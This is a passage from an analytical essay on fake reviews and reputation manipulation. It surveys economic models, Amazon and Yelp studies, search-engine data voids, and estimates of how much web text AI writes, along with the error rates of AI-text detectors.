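Readers would need none of these corrections if they could recognise firm-made content. They sometimes can, as with a press release on a company's own site. But astroturfing is designed to hide the firm's role, and the survey evidence on fake reviews suggests that shoppers misjudge which products have them. Readers who can't tell firm-made pages from independent ones have to doubt both equally.

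Suppose half the firms in a trade are good. A search turns up a favourable page for 90 percent of the good firms and 30 percent of the bad ones. The chance that a firm with such a page is good is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75 percent

The bad firms then commission pages until 80 percent of them have one. Out of 100 firms, 45 good ones and 40 bad ones now have a favourable page, so the chance that a firm with such a page is good falls to 45/85, or 53 percent. Having no page also becomes a weaker sign that a firm is bad, since one in three firms without a page is now good, up from one in eight.

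An informed reader, who knows that bad firms have manipulated their pages, puts the chance that a firm with a favourable page is good at 53 percent. A naive reader still puts it at 75 percent. Suppose that hiring a good firm leaves a customer $40 better off and hiring a bad one leaves her $60 worse off, so that hiring makes sense only if the chance of a good firm is above 60 percent. Before the manipulation, both readers hired firms with favourable pages and gained $15 on average. Afterwards, the naive reader keeps hiring them and loses about $7 on average, while the informed reader hires nobody and gains nothing.

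So the informed reader saves the $7 but can't get back the $15. Nobody has deceived her, but she is worse off because the page no longer helps her choose. The 45 good firms with favourable pages also lose her business, although they did nothing to cause this.

A reader who recognises planted pages and ignores them still hasn't seen the complaints they displaced. In Holmström's formula, by contrast, the manager's talent is always part of the result, so an employer can recover it by subtraction.

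### When better firms manipulate more

The flood of favourable pages in the example did harm because bad firms commissioned it. Suppose instead that the share of bad firms with a page stays at 30 percent, while good firms, worried about being overlooked, commission pages until all of them have one. This manipulation helps buyers, because a firm with a favourable page now has a 77 percent chance of being good, slightly more than before, and a firm without one is certainly bad.

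Dellarocas showed that this result is general. Consumers learn more from a manipulated forum than from an honest one if each firm's manipulation rises with its true quality, and less if it falls. In his model, manipulation rises with quality when a firm's profit, after paying for the manipulation, is supermodular in quality and manipulation, which means that an extra planted message adds more to the profit of a better firm.

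Whether planted reviews mislead buyers depends on how many customers they win and how much each customer is worth. Suppose ten planted reviews cost $300 and bring any hotel five extra guests. A good hotel earns $100 from each guest, because many of them return, and a bad one earns $40. The good hotel gains $200 by planting the reviews and the bad one loses $100, so only the good hotel does it. But a good hotel may already be nearly full thanks to honest reviews. If the planted reviews bring it one extra guest and bring the bad hotel ten, the good hotel loses $200 and the bad one gains $100, so only the bad hotel plants them and buyers are misled.

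Other models differ on whether better or worse firms manipulate more. In Mayzlin (2006), *Promotional Chat on the Internet*, two firms plant messages that consumers cannot distinguish from real recommendations. The messages persuade consumers even though they know some are planted, and the worse firm spends more on them. Aköz and colleagues find that the answer depends on price. In their model, a firm of high or low quality sets a price and decides how far to inflate its reviews, and each buyer purchases if the reviews look good enough for the price. Inflating reviews is profitable because it persuades buyers who would otherwise have narrowly decided against buying. When the price is high, buyers demand excellent reviews. The high-quality firm has more buyers close to that standard, so it inflates more, and consumers gain. When the price is low, the low-quality firm has more buyers close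 to the standard and inflates more.

Which firms manipulate more depends on how the price compares with the quality buyers expect before reading anything. If half of firms sell a product worth $100 and the rest sell a worthless one, buyers expect a value of $50. At a price of $70 the good firms inflate more, and at $30 the bad ones do. At exactly $50 both inflate equally, buyers end up with the beliefs they would have had without manipulation, and the spending has no effect, as in the simple signal-jamming model. These results assume that good and bad firms charge the same price. If bad firms sometimes cut their prices and sometimes imitate the prices of good firms, manipulation always raises bad firms' sales and leaves consumers worse off.

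Defensive flooding looks more like the harmful pattern. Companies order it to hide information about themselves, so those with the worst records have the most to gain from an additional page. Frankel and Kartik think a similar pattern is plausible for paid reviews, because unscrupulous sellers may also cut corners on their products. If the negative correlation between quality and gaming ability is strong enough, a very high rating can even become a sign of low quality. In their formula, with a correlation of −0.5 and equal variation in both, this happens once the stakes exceed 2. The libelled contractor is the exception, since he runs a good firm and has an unusually strong reason to flood.

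### Naive and aware readers

Real audiences include both informed and naive readers, and a manipulator has to write for both at once. Knapp (2026), in *Fake reviews and naive consumers*, models a shopper who reads one review and then chooses between a product and an alternative. Quality and the review's rating both range from 0 to 1. An honest reviewer reports the truth, while a fake one knows nothing about the product and wants the shopper to buy it. Naive shoppers believe the review, while aware shoppers know it may be fake but can't tell whether it is.

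A fake reviewer varies his ratings and favours high ones, because if he always gave a perfect 1, aware shoppers would learn to ignore every perfect score. If half of reviews are fake, half of shoppers are naive and every level of quality is equally common, Knapp's equations imply that fake reviews run from about 0.76 to 1. An aware shopper who reads 0.8 estimates the quality at 0.71, and one who reads a perfect 1 estimates only 0.51. She can trust any review below 0.76 completely, because no fake review is that low.

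An awareness campaign leads the fake reviewer to write more moderate praise, because there are fewer naive shoppers to impress and aware ones might believe it. Shoppers who remain naive benefit because the fakes they believe are less extreme. Shoppers who were already aware lose because some of the moderate reviews they used to trust are now fake. If nearly everyone becomes aware, the range of fake reviews starts at 0.59, and shoppers learn the same thing from every review above that.

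Applying Knapp's formulas to this market gives the average value that each kind of shopper ends up with:

| Market | Naive shopper | Aware shopper |
|---|---|---|
| All reviews honest | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| No reviews at all | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Half the reviews fake, half the shoppers naive | 0.593 | 0.640 |
| Half the reviews fake, nearly all shoppers aware | 0.611 | 0.638 |

The campaign barely hurts aware shoppers, and the remaining naive ones gain about ten times as much as the aware ones lose. Shoppers who become aware through the campaign gain the most, from 0.593 to 0.638. Knapp proves that a small increase in awareness helps shoppers as a whole when nearly all of them are naive or nearly all are aware, and his numerical results for the cases in between generally agree. But even when nearly everyone is aware, shoppers keep only about a third of the benefit that honest reviews would have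 given them. Naive shoppers do worse in both markets flooded with fake reviews than they would with no reviews.

Some of the correction may come from honest reviewers. In Knapp's model, honest reviewers who write strategically to help shoppers understate their praise. A guest who loved a hotel gives it a lower score than it deserves, because full marks would look planted. If all honest reviewers did this, fake reviewers would have to tone down their praise too, and naive shoppers would be as safe as aware ones. When half of reviews are fake, this works only if fewer than about 17 percent of shoppers are naive.

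Raising awareness can also harm readers who remain naive. Knapp contrasts his model with a 2007 model by Kartik and colleagues, in which aware readers know exactly how biased the writer is and so correct fully for his exaggeration. Naive readers restrain that writer, because wild claims would push their beliefs further than even he wants. As more readers become aware, he exaggerates more, which hurts the remaining naive readers but does not hurt aware ones. That model probably suits content with a known author, such as a company's press releases, and Knapp's suits anonymous reviews. Advice to "be sceptical of what you read" could therefore have opposite effects on the most trusting readers, depending on whether the content has a known author.

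### Evidence that would separate the cases

A hotel's bookings can rise after it buys reviews even if readers correct for manipulation accurately on average. In the signal-jamming model, readers subtract the usual 0.4 stars, so a hotel that adds 0.8 looks better than it is and wins bookings. A rise in bookings therefore shows that buying reviews pays a firm that does more of it than readers expect, but not that readers misjudge the general level of manipulation.

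Researchers learn more from measures of quality that firms can't manipulate, such as laboratory tests, health inspections or product return rates. They can then check who manipulates, how well ratings predict quality and what buyers believed before they paid.

| Case | Ratings and true quality | Buyers' beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Equal inflation that buyers know about | Ratings rise but rank firms as well as before | Right on average and as precise as before |
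| Unequal gaming ability | Ratings predict quality less well, especially where stakes are high | Right on average but vaguer; buyers rely less on ratings |
| Better firms manipulate more | Ratings predict quality better than honest ones would | More precise |
| Naive buyers | Any of these | Too favourable; buyers of manipulated products regret it more often |

A survey can test beliefs directly. In the example of the favourable pages, researchers would ask readers how likely a firm with such a page is to be good. Answers near 53 percent would suggest that readers are informed, and answers near 75 percent that they are naive. An average between the two could mean that some readers are informed and others naive, or that everybody corrects a little, so the researchers would also need the individual answers.

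Knapp's model also predicts that fake reviews will become less glowing as buyers grow more aware of them. In an experiment he cites, people with a conflict of interest issued less inflated credit ratings when the investors reading them were more sophisticated. He suggests that Amazon's labels for verified purchases could be used to test the prediction on real reviews, since the labels probably alerted shoppers to fake ones. The test would require the date the labels appeared, but Knapp could find only online sources that put it at around 2013.

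## What fake reviews show

Fake reviews are the best-measured form of reputation manipulation. Outsiders seldom see a reputation firm's contracts or learn what a campaign earned its client. But many Amazon sellers recruit reviewers in Facebook groups that researchers can join, and Amazon displays each product's price, rating and sales rank. Customers also rate products after using them, which gives a rough measure of quality. Researchers can therefore see who buys fake reviews, how the reviews affect sales and who is harmed.

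### A market on Facebook

For *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022) sent research assistants into groups where sellers seek fake reviews, to record the products and the dates. They found about 1,500 such products between October 2019 and June 2020. Gandhi and Hollenbeck (2023) reported in *The Welfare Consequences of Fake Reviews*, slides for the US Federal Trade Commission, that the assistants watched about 23 groups a week. The average group had 16,000 members and 568 posts by sellers a day.

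A seller or broker posts a photo of the product without a link, which makes it harder for Amazon's software to trace. A group member buys the product on Amazon and leaves a five-star review, which Amazon marks as a verified purchase. The seller then refunds the price through PayPal and sometimes adds $5 to $10. Reviewers often don't test the product or even open the box.

Gandhi and Hollenbeck compare two products that both sell for $25, a worse one that costs $15 to make and a better one that costs $20. For each fake review, the seller gives up the product and pays the sales tax, PayPal's fee and Amazon's commission, here 8 percent. That comes to about $19 for the worse product and $24 for the better one. A genuine sale earns $8 on the worse product and $3 on the better one, so a fake review pays for itself after 2.4 extra sales of the worse product but only after 8.1 extra sales of the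 better one.

If most markets work this way, worse sellers should buy more fake reviews, which is the pattern that harms buyers in Dellarocas's theory.

### Ratings and sales

*Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, an overview by He and colleagues, reports that after a seller began recruiting reviewers, the number of new reviews nearly doubled and their average rating rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5. The rise began to fade after two weeks. Sales increased from about 16 units a week to about 20, and the products moved up in Amazon's search results and stayed there for at least several weeks.

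Many sellers who bought reviews also cut prices and advertised more at the same time, so the reviews may not have caused all of the improvement in sales. In mid-March 2020 Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual, and sellers who had recruited reviewers just before or during the purge gained few reviews or none. To help isolate the effect of reviews, Sherry He and colleagues compared these sellers with those who recruited at other times. They found that buying reviews improved a product's sales rank by about 16 percent. Sales rank is a product's position in a list ordered by sales, so this does not mean that it sold 16 percent more units.

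The comparison is fair only if Amazon's choice of targets was unrelated to their sales prospects. He and colleagues found that the two groups looked alike and had similar sales trends before the purge. The purge also took place in the first weeks of the pandemic, when demand for some goods jumped. The estimate accounts for weekly changes that affected all products, but it could still be off if the pandemic affected the two groups differently.

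When sellers stopped recruiting fake reviewers, the average weekly rating fell from 4.4 stars to 4.1 within eight weeks. The share of one-star reviews rose, especially for newer products, and sales declined. He and colleagues concluded that most sellers who buy fake reviews have poor products.

The share of one-star reviews rises partly because the planted reviews stop. Suppose a product gets 12 reviews a week, of which six are planted and one is a genuine one-star complaint. When the planted reviews stop, the complaint's share doubles from 8 to 17 percent, even though customers' opinions haven't changed. But this does not explain why ratings ended up at 4.1, below the 4.3 that products averaged before recruiting began.

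### Which sellers buy

In *Misinformation and Mistrust*, Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2025) used the same sample of products to estimate how fake reviews affect a whole market (their 2024 draft explains the methods in detail). They classified anyone who had given five stars to several products with bought reviews as a fake reviewer. These people wrote 47 percent of the five-star reviews on products whose sellers were known to buy reviews, and 0.6 percent of the reviews on honest sellers' products.

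They then removed the suspected fakes and estimated quality from the remaining reviews. A genuine customer had a 41 percent chance of leaving a positive review on the average manipulated product and a 64 percent chance on the average honest one. The gap may be somewhat overstated, since the method could also discard real praise from people who like several of the manipulated products.

Shoppers couldn't see this gap in the ratings. Products that bought reviews displayed 4.34 stars on average, and their close competitors displayed 4.31. Without the fakes, the manipulated products would have had about 0.7 stars less. If 47 percent of a product's reviews are fake and 41 percent of the genuine ones are positive, the positive share overall is

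0.47 + 0.53 × 0.41 = 69 percent

That is better than the 64 percent of the average honest product.

Sellers who pay for reviews aren't always worse than other sellers. Gandhi and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Li, Tadelis and Zhou of Taobao, a Chinese shopping site with a programme that rewards reviews. Better sellers were more likely to join, and the market worked better as a result. In such programmes, the reviewer usually gets the same payment for praise as for criticism, which favours sellers whose products people like. In the Facebook groups, the seller pays only for five-star reviews, so a bad product gets the same review as a good one.

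### Twelve cents on the dollar

An experiment can measure shoppers' losses more directly because the researchers know which product is best. *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* (Akesson, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) reports one with a representative sample of 10,000 people in the United Kingdom. Participants chose a type of product, browsed a site that resembled Amazon and picked one of five equally priced products. One was better than the others, one was worse and three were average. Some participants saw fake praise for the worst product, and a control group saw none.

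Fake reviews led more people to choose worse products, at a cost of about 12 cents for each dollar spent. The effect was smaller for people who distrusted reviews and larger for frequent online shoppers.

Some participants also received a short lesson on fake reviews, which cut the loss by 44 percent, to just under 7 cents. But in *Five Stars Only*, a report from the advocacy group Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, Osborne (2026) says that awareness campaigns do little against fake reviews. People may follow advice better during an experiment than months after seeing it.

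The 12-cent estimate is probably too high for ordinary shopping. All five products cost the same, so participants could not use price to judge quality, and the fake reviews were always for the worst product. Honest sellers also could not respond by cutting their prices, and such price cuts matter a good deal in the estimates for Amazon.

### Can shoppers tell?

In July 2023, Gandhi and colleagues tested whether shoppers know how common fake reviews are and which products have them. The 401 participants, who had all passed reading and attention checks, estimated on average that 31 of 100 random Amazon products had bought fake reviews, compared with 19 percent in the researchers' data.

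Each participant then saw ten real product pages and estimated the chance that the product had bought reviews. The average estimate was 42 percent for products that had and 39 percent for honest ones. In a later survey, 100 people could also read the reviews, and those who did averaged 35.2 percent for manipulated products and 34.8 percent for honest ones. People were most suspicious of high ratings, especially when a product had few reviews.

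The payment scheme was flawed because it rewarded exaggeration. A participant who answered x percent received x cents if the product had bought reviews and 100 − x cents if it had not. Someone who thought the chance was 40 percent could expect 52 cents for saying so, but 60 cents for answering zero. The answers may therefore not be participants' exact beliefs. The same scheme applied to both kinds of product, though, so it does not explain why people could hardly tell them apart.

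Participants also underestimated the share of reviews that are fake when a seller buys them. They guessed 38 percent, while the researchers estimated 47 percent. A shopper who knew that a seller had bought reviews, and saw that 69 percent of the product's reviews were positive, would use the 38 percent guess to estimate its quality at 50 percent instead of 41.

Shoppers in this market are partly informed. They overestimate how many sellers cheat, underestimate how much each of those sellers cheats, and can't tell which sellers they are.

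### Misinformation and mistrust

Gandhi and colleagues separate misinformation, where a shopper believes an inflated rating and buys the wrong product, from mistrust, where a shopper suspects every rating. A suspicious shopper estimates

expected quality = chance of faking × quality if faked + (1 − chance of faking) × displayed quality

If 90 percent of a product's reviews are positive, but a shopper thinks there is a 40 percent chance that they are faked and the product deserves only 60 percent, the shopper will expect the deserved share to be 78 percent. The shopper lowers their estimate of an honest product with the same reviews by the same amount, even if no seller in the market has bought fake reviews.

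To measure the two effects, they estimated how sales respond to price and expected quality, using the survey answers as shoppers' beliefs in the model. They then simulated the same markets with and without fake reviews, and with trusting and suspicious shoppers, allowing sellers to change their prices. The table gives the results from the 2024 draft.

| Simulated market | Shoppers' welfare | Units sold by products that buy reviews | Units sold by honest products | Amazon's revenue |
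|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fakes, shoppers trust ratings | Baseline | 662,000 | 4.46 million | $18.77 million |
| Fakes, shoppers trust ratings | −0.79% | 844,000 | 4.35 million | $18.90 million |
| No fakes, shoppers suspicious | +0.15% | 642,000 | 4.40 million | $18.44 million |
| Fakes, shoppers suspicious (closest to reality) | −0.68% | 830,000 | 4.28 million | $18.59 million |

Misinformation does nearly all the harm to shoppers. Mistrust alone causes many mistakes, but most are small because a shopper who doubts one decent product usually buys another that is almost as good. Mistrust also makes sellers compete harder on price, since a good rating no longer sets a product apart. In the 2024 draft, this left shoppers slightly better off than full trust would. The 2025 version finds only that lower prices largely offset the harm from mistrust.

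In the example of the favourable pages, by contrast, informed readers faced fixed prices, hired nobody, and lost everything they had gained from the pages. Amazon's shoppers have close substitutes, so sellers must offer discounts to win them back.

When fake reviews were present and shoppers were suspicious of reviews, the median seller of a manipulated product raised its price by 23 cents, and the median honest seller cut its price by 6 cents. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets*, which summarises the 2025 paper, products that bought reviews sold 27.2 percent more units and honest products sold 4.4 percent fewer. In the 2024 draft, these figures were 25.4 and 4.1 percent.

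The loss to shoppers is less certain. The 2024 draft gives it as about 24 cents, or 1 percent of the median price, in its introduction, but as 15 cents in its results. The total loss in the simulation is $1.08 million on 5.1 million units, or 21 cents a unit. The 15-cent figure seems to average over everyone in the market, including people who bought nothing. By any of these figures, the loss per dollar is far below the 12 cents in the British experiment.

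Honest sellers lose more from fake reviews than shoppers do. In the simulation, sellers who bought reviews gained $3.74 million in profit, while honest sellers lost $4.27 million, shoppers lost $1.08 million and Amazon lost $0.18 million in revenue. Together, they lost about $1.48 for each dollar the review buyers gained, and $1.14 of that came from honest sellers. The gain does not appear to deduct the cost of the reviews, and deducting it would make the ratio higher.

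### Amazon's incentive to clean up

Amazon takes a share of each sale, so it earns more when shoppers overestimate products and less when they doubt them. The simulation's baseline is the market with fake reviews and suspicious shoppers. From there, Amazon's revenue would rise by about 1 percent if it removed every fake and shoppers learned of it, but fall by 0.8 percent if it removed them quietly and shoppers stayed suspicious. Revenue would rise most, by 1.7 percent, if shoppers came to trust the ratings while the fakes stayed.

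Removing fake reviews costs Amazon money whatever shoppers believe about its enforcement. The gain comes from shoppers' trust, which Amazon could in principle win by advertising strict enforcement and doing just enough to make the claim credible.

Versions of the paper differ on whether fake reviews help Amazon overall. According to the text of the 2024 draft, they slightly raise its revenue, but the simulation results in the same draft show a fall, and the 2025 version concludes that fake reviews "ultimately harm the platform". Because the simulation results and the 2025 version agree, the safer reading is that Amazon would gain a little from removing fake reviews if shoppers believed they were gone, but has a weak incentive to pay for removing them.

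The model leaves out fines and the cost of enforcement, and it can't show what Amazon intends. Amazon does remove fake reviews, as it did in the purge of March 2020. Osborne reports that Canada's Competition Bureau is examining whether Amazon has a "business interest" in letting fakes remain but has made no finding. The Bureau wanted Amazon's data for the case, but the Federal Court of Appeal upheld a refusal to order their release, according to Canadian Grocer's *Competition Bureau loses bid for Amazon data in fake reviews case* (2026).

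### Do sellers fake in self-defence?

A seller may buy fake reviews because they are profitable, even without provocation from a rival. If the motive is defensive, faking should increase after the seller's own ratings fall or when competitors are close. Two studies looked for this pattern among local businesses such as hotels and restaurants, whose rivals researchers can locate on a map.

Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, compared reviews of the same hotels on two travel sites. Expedia accepted reviews only from its own customers, while anyone could post on TripAdvisor. Independent hotels with single-property owners stood to gain most from fake reviews, and they had more positive reviews on TripAdvisor relative to Expedia. Hotels near them had relatively more negative reviews on TripAdvisor, which suggests that some owners were posting fake negative reviews of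 their neighbours.

Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, studied restaurants on Yelp and treated the reviews that Yelp's filter had set aside, about 16 percent, as probable fakes. Restaurants were more likely to fake praise when they had few reviews or had recently received bad ones, and chains faked less. When competition increased, restaurants received more negative reviews that the filter set aside. The filter is an imperfect measure because it may be more likely to flag a burst of praise that follows a complaint.

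Both studies support the idea that firms fake reviews to protect a weak reputation. They offer less support for the idea of an arms race, in which one firm's fake praise for itself prompts another firm to do the same. Where rivals were close, the clearest sign of faking was criticism of the rival.

Posting fake negative reviews of a rival is rarely profitable on Amazon, because the attacker has to buy the rival's product at full price and many of the customers it drives away go to other sellers. On TripAdvisor, such attacks were nearly free because anyone could post a review. Rules about who may post can therefore change which businesses fake reviews target, as well as how many fake reviews there are.

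Osborne plausibly argues that honest sellers are tempted to buy reviews because their competitors do and they have no other recourse, but she doesn't count how many have done so. In simulations by Gandhi and colleagues, most products that bought reviews recovered the cost of the first one within a few quarters, while only about half of honest products would have done so after two years if they had bought one. Many honest sellers therefore have a financial reason not to buy reviews, apart from conscience or the risk that Amazon will delist them.

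The simulations also cannot show whether sellers retaliate, because they take as given which sellers cheat. A direct test would follow a product's competitors from the week its seller began buying reviews and count how many later appeared in the same groups.

### AI and the detection of fakes

The best data on fake reviews come from 2019 and 2020, before the public had chatbots that could write a fluent review. AI probably changes less on Amazon than on sites that accept reviews from anyone, because a language model can't supply a customer account or a purchase. A seller on Amazon pays the reviewer at most $10 for the writing, and often nothing, while the refund and fees cost about as much as the product.

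AI text threatens detection methods that rely on wording. Hollenbeck told the science magazine Nautilus that many of these methods already worked badly because fake reviewers have a strong financial reason to sound authentic. People who read reviews in the survey by Gandhi and colleagues were no better at spotting fakes.

Researchers have had more success identifying products with bought reviews by using the network of reviewers. Sellers in the Facebook groups draw on the same limited pool of reviewers, so their products have unusually many reviewers in common. Gandhi and colleagues used a classifier based mainly on this overlap, along with text, photographs and product details. It was correct 86 percent of the time about whether a product's seller had bought reviews for it.

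An error rate of 14 percent is too high to justify punishing sellers on this evidence alone. If 190 of 1,000 products have bought reviews and the classifier is equally accurate for products with and without them, it would correctly flag 163 products and wrongly flag 113. About four in ten flagged products would therefore have no bought reviews.

Outsiders can also use this method. Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues (2026) argue in *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns* that regulators, journalists and consumers can find suspicious reviewers and sellers from public information, without a platform's internal data. Better AI writing would not hide the overlap in reviewers as long as sellers kept recruiting the same people.

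AI also affects how shoppers read reviews. Amazon introduced AI-written review summaries in August 2023. Its software finds the themes that reviewers mention most often, judges the tone of the reviews that mention them, and uses a small language model to write a paragraph. Reviews that mention none of these themes don't affect the summary.

In *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews*, a preliminary draft, Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that summaries based on common themes favour fake reviews, because people who have barely used a product write generic praise that contains those themes. A customer who describes how the handle broke on a camping trip may mention none of them and so not count at all. In the paper's data, known fake reviews mentioned 0.40 of Amazon's themes on average, and authentic ones mentioned 0.21.

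They then studied 16,851 products on Amazon, using credibility grades from RateBud, a commercial site that rates reviews. Suspicious products had more positive summaries than others with the same average rating. After Amazon introduced summaries, the suspicious products' sales ranks improved by about 20 percent relative to comparable products. The sales ranks of products that Amazon sells itself, which rarely have fake reviews, worsened by about 10 percent relative to others.

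The evidence on the summaries' tone is fairly convincing, because the gap between Amazon's own products and other sellers' disappeared above about $100, where refunding reviewers becomes too expensive for fake reviews to be common. The sales result is weaker. RateBud's grades are estimates, and Zhai and Ching collected them in 2025 for sales made between 2022 and 2024. If a seller bought reviews to increase a product's sales, that product would appear in their data as one that grew after the summaries arrived.

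### From reviews to search results and AI answers

Readers probably have trouble identifying fakes in search results too. Shoppers on Amazon knew that manipulation was common and could examine a product's rating, review count and reviews, yet they could hardly tell which products had fake reviews. Someone reading an executive's profile has fewer clues. Fakes in search results should also burden honest rivals, as fake reviews do.

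Bought ratings also faded within weeks, which gives sellers a reason to keep paying. Search positions may last longer, as they did on Amazon, but rivals can displace them.

A fake review on Amazon costs roughly the price of the product, which limits how many a seller can buy. An AI-written page on a company's own site costs almost nothing. Cost may therefore not deter honest firms from publishing such pages, as it deters many honest sellers from buying fake reviews.

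Product markets also correct themselves in ways that search does not. A customer who buys a bad humidifier because of fake praise can warn the next shopper with a one-star review, but a university that accepts a donation because of a flattering profile has no similar place to report its mistake. Sellers also cut prices when shoppers distrust ratings, and nothing equivalent happens when people distrust the profile of an ambassador or a convicted fraudster. The finding that mistrust does little net harm to shoppers should therefore not be applied to such profiles.

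Fake reviews leave genuine ones on the page, where a patient shopper can still sort by one star and read the complaints. But when new pages push an older page far down the search results, most readers won't see it. The new pages may also be accurate, and then a measure of harm based on false praise, such as the estimate of 12 cents on the dollar, would show no loss.

Google earns most of its money from advertising rather than a share of sales, so inflated praise doesn't raise its revenue as directly as it raises Amazon's. But like Amazon, Google profits when users believe its results are free of manipulation, which they can't easily check.

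Zhai and Ching's result suggests checking AI answers for a bias towards repeated claims. A system that builds its answers from whatever its sources repeat most often would favour a company that published the same few claims on thirty pages over a customer who described one bad experience in detail.

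## What search results show

There is less evidence on crowding out in search results than on fake reviews. Nobody has directly measured crowding out by reputation campaigns, but researchers have measured what appears in the results for some kinds of search and how much of the web is now machine-written.

### Searches with little competition

Search results for "best headphones" are hard to dominate, because magazines, shops and forums have competed for them for years. Results for the name of a regional roofing firm or a new food supplement are much easier to dominate, because few independent writers have mentioned it. Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, coined the term data void in 2018 for a search that turns up few results or none, usually because the query is obscure or rare.

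To make up 90 percent of the material about its name, a company has to publish nine pages for every independent one. If each page costs $100 to write and place (an invented figure), outnumbering one complaint this way costs $900, and outnumbering fifty costs $45,000. Search engines also help whoever publishes on a subject that has little other coverage. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*, the researcher danah boyd recalls that search engines never used to tell people when there was too little information on a subject. Their designers wanted them to return something, so a company's own pages could fill results that nobody else was competing for.

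Golebiewski and boyd's *Data Voids* warns about conspiracy theorists and other propagandists, but the voids it describes have commercial counterparts. When news sends many people searching for a name that few had searched for before, the results for some hours consist of whatever pages already existed. Somebody can also coin a term and write everything about it before others hear of it, as companies do with product names. People also keep searching for terms that most writers have dropped, such as the old name of a firm that rebranded after a scandal. A search engine that favours new pages will then show the few that exist, and the firm may be the only party with a reason to write them.

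The words people search for can also affect which pages they find. If a battery maker calls fires "thermal events", people who search for that phrase will find the company's pages, while people who search for "fires" will find newspaper articles.

Golebiewski and boyd recommend that search engines and publishers work together to fill risky data voids with good content. Reputation firms offer something similar, except that the subject of the search pays for the content. This does no harm when there is nothing to hide, as when a new bakery publishes a description of itself. It becomes a problem when the void contains one or two complaints, because so few complaints cost the least to bury and are the only independent information a buyer could have found.

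### A year of product searches

The main long-term study of search quality, *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024), covers searches that many publishers compete to rank for. The researchers wrote 7,392 queries, such as "best headphones" and "best anvils", and collected the top 20 results for each from Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo. They got Google's results through Startpage, which passes them on. They collected 6.6 million results in all, first in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. For comparison, they ran the same queries on ChatNoir, a research engine that ranks pages by matching words.

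The researchers looked mainly for affiliate links, which earn the publisher a commission when a reader clicks through to a shop and buys. They found these links on 29 percent of Google's results and just over 40 percent of Bing's and DuckDuckGo's, but on only 2.35 percent of pages in a large web archive. Much of that difference is harmless, since people who search for the best headphones want reviews, which often carry affiliate links. ChatNoir, a search engine covering part of the same archive, returned them on 18 percent of its results. That is a fairer comparison with Google's 29 percent, although ChatNoir also found fewer reviews.

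On average, pages nearer the top had more affiliate links, longer text and more repetitive wording. These averages are a poor guide to any single page. Bevendorff and colleagues sorted the most frequent sites by hand. Of 45 in the Google results, 14 were magazines, 14 were shops, seven produced low-quality product lists in bulk and four were plain spam. Only one was devoted to real product tests. The two raters disagreed about a dozen sites, mostly over whether a site was a magazine or a bulk producer of lists, and gave those sites the benefit of the doubt.

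Spam sites usually disappeared after Google changed its ranking, but affiliate pages slowly recovered between changes. By the end of the year, Google's results had somewhat less affiliate spam than at the start. Bing cut the number of affiliate links on its most link-heavy results by almost 70 percent between February and August 2023. However, the wording of the results grew more repetitive on all the engines.

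This study is good evidence that publishers who write for money can take most of the results for a popular search. It's weaker evidence about reputation management, because an affiliate publisher usually earns its commission whichever headphones the reader buys, so it has little reason to hide criticism of any one brand.

### How much of the web machines write

That study ended less than ten months after ChatGPT's release. Most later counts of AI text have used Common Crawl, a public archive that copies billions of web pages about once a month.

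The highest estimates of AI-written content are for new articles. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a study by the SEO marketing agency Graphite, classified 55,400 English articles published between January 2020 and March 2026. The share written mainly by AI reached 36 percent within a year of ChatGPT's launch and about 50 percent by early 2025, where it has stayed. Graphite included only pages whose code labels them as articles. Publishers who add such labels probably care more than most about search rankings, so the figure may be too high for the web as a whole.

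Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found strong signs of AI writing in 10 percent of 10,000 English pages collected in July 2026 for the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* Older pages bring that share down, and among pages published after ChatGPT's launch it was over a third. But according to Pew's account of the methods, only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a publication date in their code, so the higher figure is probably based on 1,500 pages or fewer.

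Visokay and colleagues estimated that AI had written or edited 24 percent of pages across all languages and 32.8 percent of pages in English. The English figure is about three times Pew's 10 percent, although Pew used the same archive and the same main detector, Open Pangram, for almost the same month. Part of the gap arises because Visokay and colleagues corrected for AI pages that the detector misses. If it catches 72 percent of them, as it did in one benchmark, the same correction would raise Pew's figure to about 14 percent. Visokay and colleagues also left out pages with very little text and counted all pages edited by AI, while Pew counted edited pages only if the editing was substantial. Nobody has tested how much each of these choices affects the estimates.

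Graphite's flat trend and the steep one estimated by Visokay and colleagues can both be right. If half of new articles are AI-written every year, the AI share of the whole web keeps rising towards half as they accumulate. This doesn't explain the faster growth since early 2025, which may be due to people publishing more pages or using AI to rewrite old ones.

*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) classified whole sites instead of individual pages. It scored 15 pages from each site with Binoculars, a free detector that measures how predictable a text is to a language model, and used the spread of scores to decide whether machines had written most of the site. Among sites new to its Common Crawl sample, the share that was mostly machine-written rose from 2 percent in late 2022 to 25 percent in the first half of 2025. The share was 20.9 percent in 2026, but that drop may not be real.

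### Errors in the detectors

AI detectors have trouble keeping up with new language models. In 2025, He and Govindan's method missed only about 2 percent of the test sites they made with an AI tool from the website company Wix. In September 2026, after Wix overhauled the tool, the method recognised none of the 67 new sites they made with it. It also missed every test site they made with several of the year's leading models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. A commercial detector from Pangram correctly classified every page in a test that included the new Wix sites, but checking 100,000 sites with it would cost more than $100,000, compared with about $300 for He and Govindan's free method.

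False alarms inflate the counts. In the study by Visokay and colleagues, Open Pangram flagged 4.5 percent of English pages from before 2022, which were almost certainly not written by AI. It flagged 28.5 percent of pages that mixed English with another language. The study subtracted these errors, but anyone relying on the raw flags would mislabel many human-written websites as AI-generated. In *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, Liang (2026) tested seven earlier detectors, which wrongly flagged more than half of a set of English essays by non-native speakers. A detector could therefore be more likely to flag a Portuguese hotel that writes its own English than a rival that hired a native copywriter.

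### How much of it people see

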